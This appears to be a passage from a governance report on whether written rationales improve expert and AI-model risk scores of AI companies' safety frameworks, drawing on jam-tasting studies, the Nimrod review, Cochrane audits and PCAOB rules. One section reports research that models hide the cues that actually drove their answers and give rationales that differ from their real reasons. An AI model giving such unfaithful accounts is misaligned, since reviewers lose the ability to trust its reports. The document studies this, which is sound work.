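Sometimes the written reasons do determine the score, but they leave out what the assessor knew best. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with those of trained experts at 0.55. The correlation was 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. These students seem to have thought of reasons that were easy to express, such as chunkiness, and then adopted preferences to match.

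Later results suggest that this depends on the task. Liu cites a 2000 study by McMackin and Slovic in which deliberation made people worse at an aesthetic task, but notes that intuition does not always produce better results even on aesthetic tasks. In 2014, many laboratories took part in a large replication to test a related claim, that describing a face makes it harder to recognise. They found a clear effect when people wrote the description shortly before trying to identify the face, and a much smaller one when the timing was different.

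Having to give reasons is less likely to distort a narrow check, such as whether a framework defines a risk tolerance, than a broad grade, such as those in the AI Safety Index. An expert who has worked on many safety teams may sense that a company's procedures exist only on paper, without being able to point to a passage that proves it. If assessors can use only evidence they can cite, the grade may depend more on features that are easy to describe, such as the number of policies. A sign of this would be that experienced assessors' scores move closer to a simple count of such features after they write their rationales.

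One remedy is to collect a quick score before the rationale and keep it alongside the final score. The quick score should be anonymous, and assessors should know that nobody will ask them to defend it, to reduce the risk that they use the rationale to bolster it. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, people who had given their opinions anonymously did not write simpler thoughts afterwards. A large gap between the two scores would be worth discussing, but it would not show which is better, since a hunch about a company can come from expertise or prejudice.

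### Documents written to satisfy a requirement

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, a document meant to show with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the safety case had failed to deal with the hazard that probably caused the fire. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified".

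Nobody needed to lie for this to happen. If everybody already believes the conclusion, the document has no decision to inform, and finishing it becomes the goal. The same could happen to an AI company's risk report if the company announces a release date before anyone writes the report. The signs are fairly mundane: open questions that no one follows up, evidence that covers only what the template requires, and a conclusion that stays the same across drafts while the reasons for it change.

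Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, distinguish governance from documents that merely look like it. They had an AI model play four roles at a lending company, from system owner to senior executive, and apply a well-known American framework for managing AI risk. In all 120 responses, the model turned the framework into activities that suited its role. Only 57 responses improved the company's ability to notice, decide on or correct a problem. These included all 30 from executives but only 3 of the 30 from system owners, mostly because executives had the authority to act. Only 22 of the 120 responses plausibly reduced a risk. Simulated employees are weak evidence about real ones, but the result is consistent with the Nimrod case, where a lot of activity also changed very little.

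A company could guard against this by writing down, before it starts the report, which findings would delay the release and who could order the delay. This helps only if the findings are realistic, since a promise to stop if the model designs a working bioweapon unaided commits the company to very little.

Requiring a score alongside the text may also reduce bias in the text. Stubbs's *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations* found that when supervisors had a reason to favour or disfavour an employee, their written evaluations reflected it. This bias was weaker when they also had to give a numerical rating, perhaps because ratings tend towards the middle of the scale and supervisors want the text to match. Replacing risk scores with written assessments alone could therefore make the text more slanted.

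### Does an AI model score better if it explains first?

An AI model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before. If the model gives the score first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. Putting the explanation first makes that influence possible but does not guarantee it.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether models judge better when they explain first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) asked models to judge answers with and without an explanation before the verdict. Without the explanation, most models became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, the weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a large model to score short texts from 0 to 2. The model's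 scores agreed better with people's when it gave the score first, which also cut its output from about 150 tokens (pieces of text) to 10.

These results don't strictly conflict, because the first concerns consistency and the second concerns agreement with people. Neither involved long documents or a detailed rubric. An organisation should try both orders on a sample that people have already scored, and repeat the trial when it changes models.

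It should also ask for each score more than once. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same text ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent one. Suppose a model gives Amazon 25% in eight runs and 50% in two. Each run can include a fluent explanation of why the evidence supports its score. A reader who sees only a 25% run can't tell that the model would have defended 50% just as well. Publishing all ten scores would be more informative than publishing the best-written rationale.

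### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on rationalisation by AI judges, describes Turpin and colleagues' finding that models often used hidden cues to answer questions without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that more advanced reasoning models also seldom mentioned a hint that had clearly influenced them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that the concepts a model names can differ from the ones that change its answer.

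Spamann and Klöhn found the same gap in judges. Models also conform to the opinions they are shown. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that a clinician's stated view shifted models' medical decisions, and that the same message changed about 10% more cases when it came from a senior clinician than from a medical student. Plausible arguments that the researchers had invented to support wrong decisions could also move models away from correct ones. Anyone who asks a model to score a framework should therefore leave out their own opinion and the company's previous score.

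A faithful rationale can still mislead the company that reads it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* looks at refused requests that have several independent grounds for refusal. If the explanation gives only one, fixing that one doesn't reverse the refusal. Similarly, an AI company could add a threshold for persuasion because a rationale cited the lack of one, and still get the same score because another gap was enough to justify it.

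### Do fluent rationales mislead reviewers?

Earlier rationales can affect how persuasive later ones are, though the direction depends on the reviewer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but did not do the same for human advisers. Being right helped human advisers most clearly. The AI messages were roughly four times as long, and participants rated the AI as more persuasive, likeable and reliable, although 94% of them correctly said they were dealing with an AI. A reviewer of AI risk scores who has read fifty sound rationales may likewise find the fifty-first more convincing than it deserves to be.

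Older models wrote less useful rationales. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that only about a fifth of GPT-3's rationales helped people correct a wrong answer, and some led people into error. Current models write far better explanations, which increases the benefit of helpful rationales but also makes misleading ones harder to spot.

AI reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and be too harsh. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models that were checking compliance work and could always see the evidence of any error. Elaborate accounts of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss errors. AI reviewers are also inconsistent about whether reasons are good enough. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used 30 documents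 about human rights cases and found that models often disagreed with each other on the same document. Their agreement with a legal expert was too uncertain to rely on.

### Why cheap text is less informative

The crowd workers who had to copy an excerpt became more accurate, probably because they had to read the page to find one. A reviewer could therefore treat a specific rationale as a sign that the assessor had read the evidence. AI models make that sign less reliable, because they can produce specific text for an assessor who hasn't read any of it.

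Suppose that 60% of assessors read a framework carefully, and 95% of these write a detailed rationale. Of the careless 40%, only one in five manages it, because it takes so much work. A detailed rationale then comes from a careful assessor 88% of the time:

0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20) ≈ 0.88

If AI lets 95% of the careless assessors write detailed rationales too, the chance that a detailed rationale came from someone who did the reading falls to 60%, the same as the reviewer's estimate before seeing it. The rationales may have improved on average, but the reviewer can no longer use their detail to tell who did the reading.

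Style is no better as a guide. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) points out that a model can learn to imitate the cues people use to recognise genuine product reviews. Answers to a few questions put to the assessor in person would be harder to fake. An assessor who has read the framework can easily answer "Which passage made you hesitate?"

Courts in Shenzhen already use a system in which judges make an initial decision, a model writes reasons for it, and the judges revise those reasons (Liu and Li, 2025, *How do judges use large language models?*). This kind of delegation reinforced bias in Liu's experiment. Liu and Li expected it to strengthen what judges already believed, but their own experiment with judges gave mixed evidence. The system is attractive because it helps judges handle more cases. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*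 that the city's judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens of other cities will introduce the system.

### Governance studies that use AI assessors

In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) collected 34 files of instructions for AI coding agents and had three AI models score them. Each model gave each file a total score from 0 to 5, based on five principles such as whether the file defined success, and wrote a one-sentence rationale for each principle. The average totals were 2.24 for Claude, 2.51 for Codex and 3.68 for Gemini. Claude scored half of the files below 2.5, compared with 15% for Gemini.

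All three models scored the same principle lowest, so their scores are more useful for comparing principles than for deciding whether a file is good enough. Zietsman calls the one-sentence rationales an audit trail, but one sentence leaves little room to explain why a feature is "partial" rather than "present", and decisions of that kind would account for the gap between the models. The paper is also inconsistent about which principle was strongest. In its table, the strongest is quality gates, which check output before anyone accepts it, but in its discussion it is limits on what the agent may do.

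Simons and Broniatowski also used an AI model to score their 120 simulated responses. They told it to look for specific evidence and not to reward polish, length or confidence. This is sensible, but a model may still reward polish when told not to.

In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes that an AI judge give professional advice from other AI systems two scores, one for whether evidence supports the justification and one for whether the advice follows policy. The two scores differed for 51% of outputs in a small trial, which is a good reason to keep them separate. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that having one opaque model judge another is circular. The judge reproduced its scores on a second run, but a judge with a fixed bias would do that too.

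### A late rationale can still be checked

The best reply to these concerns is that a reviewer can test a rationale without knowing where it came from. If it says that Amazon's framework omits radiological weapons, the reviewer can check the framework, whether the claim came from a careful expert, a biased one or an AI model. A program can even check whether each quotation appears in the source. This reply seems right for narrow criteria, where a rationale written after the score is still much better than none.

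Checking quotations is less convincing as a safeguard against what a rationale leaves out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse its source's meaning through omission, even if every statement in it comes from the source. It cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, a set of 780 rationales would contain about 11 inventions and 27 omissions, and checking the quotations would catch only the inventions. Even inventions can get through if nobody looks them up. In one American appeal, a higher court threw out a trial court's order that had relied on non-existent cases cited by a lawyer.

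AI assessors do have one advantage over people, since an organisation can rerun them on altered evidence. It could add a threshold for persuasion to a copy of Amazon's framework and have the model score it several times, each in a fresh session. If the original rationale gave the missing threshold as the main reason for a score of 25% and the new scores are the same, either that was not the main reason or another gap was enough to keep the score down. Removing the company's name from another copy would test whether its reputation affected the score. A human assessor would remember the first version, so the only comparable test for people is to give the altered copy to somebody else.

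## Keeping the audit trail and measuring whether the requirement works

An organisation can rerun an AI assessor on an altered framework only if it saved the original framework, the instructions and the first scores. Human assessors' scores need similar records, because assessors forget and change jobs, and companies replace their frameworks. To let an outsider retrace a score, the audit trail should hold:

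| Record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| A saved copy of every source, with its version and date | Check quotations after the company changes its website |
| The evidence cut-off date | Tell an oversight from something that happened later |
| The version of the rubric | Tell whether the company changed or the rules did |
| Each assessor's first score, from before any discussion | Calculate how often independent readings agreed |
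| The rationale, including searches that found nothing | Test whether the evidence fits the score |
| Disagreements, and who settled them and why | See how close the decision was |
| Every later change, with its date, author and reason | Follow the score from its first version to the current one |

If an AI model gave the score, the trail also needs the model's version, the full prompt and the result of every run.

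First scores are the easiest records to lose because assessors tend to overwrite them after discussion. SaferAI's paper reports only the final scores, so readers can't work out how often the researchers initially agreed.

### Could a newcomer follow the work?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. A new version of *AS 1215*, its standard on audit records, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The records must enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to find out who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

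Under the standard, the newcomer is someone who knows auditing and has studied the company's industry. The equivalent for an AI risk score would be someone who knows the field and can use a rubric but did not work on the assessment. SaferAI's published entries do fairly well on this test, but the paper doesn't record which researcher did what, or when.

Several of the standard's other rules would suit AI risk scores:

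- Auditors must keep information they have identified on important matters that contradicts their conclusions.
- They must record disagreements about important conclusions and the basis for settling them. A team member who still disagrees should put that in writing.
- They should consider how much judgement the work took when deciding how much to write down.
- If the records don't show that the auditors did the work, a spoken explanation is not enough to prove it.
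- They must keep the records for seven years.

The standard also gives auditors 14 days after releasing a report to assemble the final set of records, a deadline that the PCAOB cut from 45 days. After that, they may not delete anything, and any document they add must carry a date, a name and a reason.

Some auditors have broken such rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) reports that the PCAOB issued an alert in April 2016 about auditors who improperly altered their records in connection with inspections. An assessor whose score is publicly criticized may be similarly tempted to improve the rationale. Corrections are welcome, but the record should show readers that they came after the criticism.

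### What open records exposed in medical reviews

Cochrane publishes reviews that combine the results of medical trials. Review authors rate each trial's risk of bias in several areas as low, unclear or high, and must print a comment supporting each rating. The Cochrane Handbook explains which evidence justifies which rating, so outsiders can check whether a comment supports its rating.

One area is whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random, for example by computer or by throwing dice. If the trial's report doesn't say how, the handbook calls for "unclear". Barcot, Boric and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews*, checked the ratings of 10,103 trials against the comments printed beside them:

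| Rating | Trials | Ratings that conflicted with the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4,951 | 983 (20%) |
| Unclear risk | 4,787 | 136 (3%) |
| High risk | 365 | 101 (28%) |
| All | 10,103 | 1,220 (12%) |

In about 80% of the conflicts, the authors chose "low" although their comment did not describe a random method. Some just wrote "assumed", and others mentioned something that sounded reassuring. In 124 cases the comment said only that a central office or similar third party had handled the randomisation, and the authors rated 123 of these trials as low risk. An assessor who gives an AI company credit for "rigorous testing" without finding out what the tests were makes much the same mistake.

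Barcot and colleagues read the comments but not the trials, so some of these ratings may have been right but inadequately explained. The share of ratings that were wrong could therefore be higher or lower than the 12% that the printed reasons failed to support.

The conflicts were more common in areas that take more judgement. Barcot, Boric and colleagues (2020), in *Adequacy of risk of bias assessment in surgical vs non-surgical trials*, found that 88% of ratings for randomisation followed the handbook, but only 71% of ratings for whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment. To check the ratings for who knew, the researchers had to work out both who knew and whether that knowledge could have affected the results. Only 24% of the "low" ratings for whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment had adequate support.

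The handbook was vague about how to treat patients who drop out of a trial. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* (Babic, Tokalic and colleagues, 2019) examined ratings explained only by the dropout rate. When more than 30% of a group had dropped out, 61% of the ratings were high, but 26% were low. Some comments explained nothing, such as "None found" for a low rating or "Unclear" for an unclear one, and 27 were blank.

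Yet only 34 of the 729 reviews gave different ratings for the same explanation. Most teams apparently applied a standard consistently, but the standard differed between teams. An organisation that scores AI companies with a single team could easily find its records consistent and never learn that another team would score the same evidence differently.

Checking the text also does not reveal disagreements about the trials themselves. In *Poor reliability between Cochrane reviewers and blinded external reviewers* (2014), outside reviewers rated 109 physical therapy trials without seeing Cochrane's ratings. The weighted kappa between their overall ratings and Cochrane's was 0.02, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

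The printed comments let researchers find thousands of doubtful ratings, but requiring comments did not prevent those ratings. Nobody knows whether the requirement reduced their number, because these studies had no comparison group of authors who were exempt from it. The records were also no help until somebody examined them, about three years after publication for many of these reviews. Barcot and colleagues could examine so many comments because Cochrane uses the same table in every review, which let them collect the comments with a program. Scoring organisations could make this kind of check easier by putting each part of a rationale in its own field.

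### Does written guidance improve agreement?

Cochrane introduced a revised tool in 2019. The paper presenting it, *RoB 2*, says that some areas of the first tool had confused people and that studies had found its ratings only moderately reliable. The new tool alone did not solve these problems. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people use it on 70 outcomes and found that they agreed poorly.

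Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, then added written instructions for the medical topic. With the instructions, agreement on the overall rating (where 1 is perfect agreement) rose to 0.11 for the first five trials and was 0.42 for the other 11. The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

Practice probably explains some of this, since the raters had worked through five trials together. The 11 other trials may also have been easier to rate. Still, the instructions seem to have been worth writing. Preparing them and practising took about 40 hours, and saving 127.5 minutes per trial would recover that time after about 19 trials, if both figures count the raters' time in the same way. The equivalent for an AI risk rubric would be a note on each criterion describing what earns 25% and what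 earns 50%.

People also have to follow the guidance. Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues found that many systematic reviews gave a whole study one rating, although the revised Cochrane tool, RoB 2, calls for a rating of each outcome (*Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor*, 2022).

### Freezing the evidence

Assessors may disagree simply because they read different versions of a document. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, rule this out by scoring a frozen copy, or snapshot, of each AI software project. They keep the rubric and other scoring rules in a signed file with a version number and a log that explains changes. Each assessment records a hash of that file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. However, their list of snapshots leaves the identifier and date blank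 for one of the five projects.

Two assessors independently scored two of the projects on 15 security controls, such as scanning code for vulnerabilities. This gave 30 pairs of scores on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores matched in 60% of pairs and differed by more than one level in only one pair. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with squared weights. An organisation should choose the weights before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to report the most flattering figure.

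Huang and colleagues published all 30 pairs of scores. In 9 of the 18 pairs that matched, both assessors gave a 0. In the other 21 pairs, where at least one assessor gave credit, they agreed only 9 times (43%). The assessors seem to have found it easier to agree that something was absent than to agree on how good it was when present.

Disputes were most common when a project described a practice in prose but had no separate file to prove it. For example, its documentation might mention security scanning without any sign that the scan runs automatically. The two assessors looked at disputed evidence again together, and if it was still ambiguous, they kept the lower score. This rule stops projects from earning credit for vague claims, but it also lowers scores. If the assessors had kept the lower score in all 12 disputes, the average would have been 0.77, compared with 0.98 for their original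 scores.

It is hard to tell how often the rule applied. The paper's main table gives the first assessor's score in all 12 disputes, including five in which that score was the higher one. Perhaps the first assessor's score stood after every second look, or the table shows the scores from before the discussion. A column for the settled score, with a brief explanation, would have made this clear.

### Change logs for companies and their assessors

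Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that both companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised outside tests of its safeguards and said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In the August version, it dropped the promise of outside tests and said it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind named three bodies that would oversee its framework in version 2.0, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

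Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons for such changes, for example because it learned that its original commitment was a poor one. Without a change log, outsiders cannot tell whether it had good reasons. Anthropic made what may be a larger change when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, but it published a long explanation that readers can dispute.

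SaferAI's paper could use a change log too, and not just for its two peer-ceiling figures. Its tables and its discussion section give different governance scores for five companies:

| Company | Tables | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 38% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 12% |

The discussion's figures are all higher, and G42's score for internal audits is 25% in one passage and 10% in another, so the discussion's figures may come from an earlier round of scoring.

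### What the records cost

Writing rationales takes most of the time. Saving a PDF or keeping a first score takes seconds, so an organisation without time for full rationales can still keep most of the audit trail.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Huang and colleagues tested only 15 of the 62 controls in their full framework because the evidence for many of the others, such as records of incident exercises, is rarely public. An assessor with inside access can examine such evidence but may not be able to publish it. One option is to keep a sealed record and publish its hash and a list of its contents on the same day. If a regulator or court later opens the record, they can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it.

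Detailed records can also create legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A company can reduce that risk by promising less or making its promises vaguer. Similarly, assessors who expect a company's lawyers to read their notes may leave out a well-founded suspicion that they can't prove.

Requiring evidence favours practices that leave evidence behind. In Huang and colleagues' system, a control scores 0 if evidence of it is missing from the files where it should appear. A team that scans its code on a private system can therefore get the same score as a team that never scans.

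### Testing the requirement

The Cochrane studies had no comparison group, but an organisation that scores AI companies could create one by requiring rationales for only a random half of its scores. With SaferAI's 780 pairs of company and criterion, the trial could work like this:

1. Within each criterion, randomly assign half of the pairs to "score only" and half to "score with rationale".
2. Have two assessors score each pair independently under the same condition. Each assessor works under both conditions in separate blocks, half of them starting with each, and knows the condition before reading the evidence.
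3. Record the time each score takes.
4. Give reviewers five minutes to check each score, with the rationale if there is one, and let them change it.
5. Have three experts score every pair from the frameworks alone, without seeing the assessors' scores or rationales or knowing the condition. The middle of their three scores is the reference answer.

The organisation should also publish how it ran the trial. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2011) asks researchers to state how many raters and items they used, how they chose them, and what the raters knew when they gave their ratings.

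Suppose the trial gave these invented results:

| | Score only | Score with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 780 | 780 |
| Matched the panel before review | 468 (60%) | 484 (62%) |
| Matched the panel after review | 507 (65%) | 608 (78%) |
| Assessor's time per score | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |

Before review, rationales raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 8, so the trial would not show whether writing them made the assessors more accurate. After review, the gain was 13 points, with an interval from 8 to 18, so the rationales clearly helped the reviewers. (The intervals here assume a correlation of 0.4 between whether one assessor matches the panel on a pair and whether the other does.) Each rationale took 8 extra minutes, so each additional correct score required about an hour of the assessors' time, which many organisations would consider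 worthwhile.

Before the trial starts, the organisation should set the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify keeping the requirement. If it is willing to spend at most 100 minutes of assessors' time on each additional correct score, rationales that add 8 minutes per score must raise accuracy after review by at least 8 percentage points. Suppose that 515 of the scores with rationales (66%) had matched the panel after review. The gain would be 1 point, with an interval from about −5 to 7. Because the whole interval is below 8, the organisation would have good reason to stop requiring rationales as a way to improve accuracy.

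A small trial could not justify that decision. With a quarter as many pairs, the same 1-point gain would have an interval from about −10 to 12, so a worthwhile benefit would still be possible. But the full trial would take about 1,300 hours, including 780 for the panel if each expert spends 20 minutes on each pair. Organisations that use similar rubrics could share the work, or one organisation could combine results from several editions.

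The double scoring also lets the organisation compare requiring rationales with hiring more assessors. Two scores without rationales take 24 minutes, only slightly longer than one score with a rationale. If the average of those two is closer to the panel's answer than a single score with a rationale, the organisation may do better to pay for a second assessor.

The trial has some weaknesses. Assessors will know that someone is checking their scores, which may make them more careful under both conditions and hide some of the benefit of rationales. If the organisation has only four assessors, the results may depend on those four people. The panel can also be wrong, so the organisation should include some factual questions with answers that anyone can verify. If the panel's experts often disagree, matching their middle score is only weak evidence that an assessor is accurate.

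Rationales can also show outsiders how a score was decided. Before dropping them, the organisation could try the PCAOB's test by giving an experienced outsider the audit trail for 30 scores, without the rationales, and asking which passage decided each score. If the outsider usually names the same passage as the assessor, the saved sources and quotations may be enough. If not, each published score still needs at least a sentence of explanation, even if writing it doesn't make the score more accurate.
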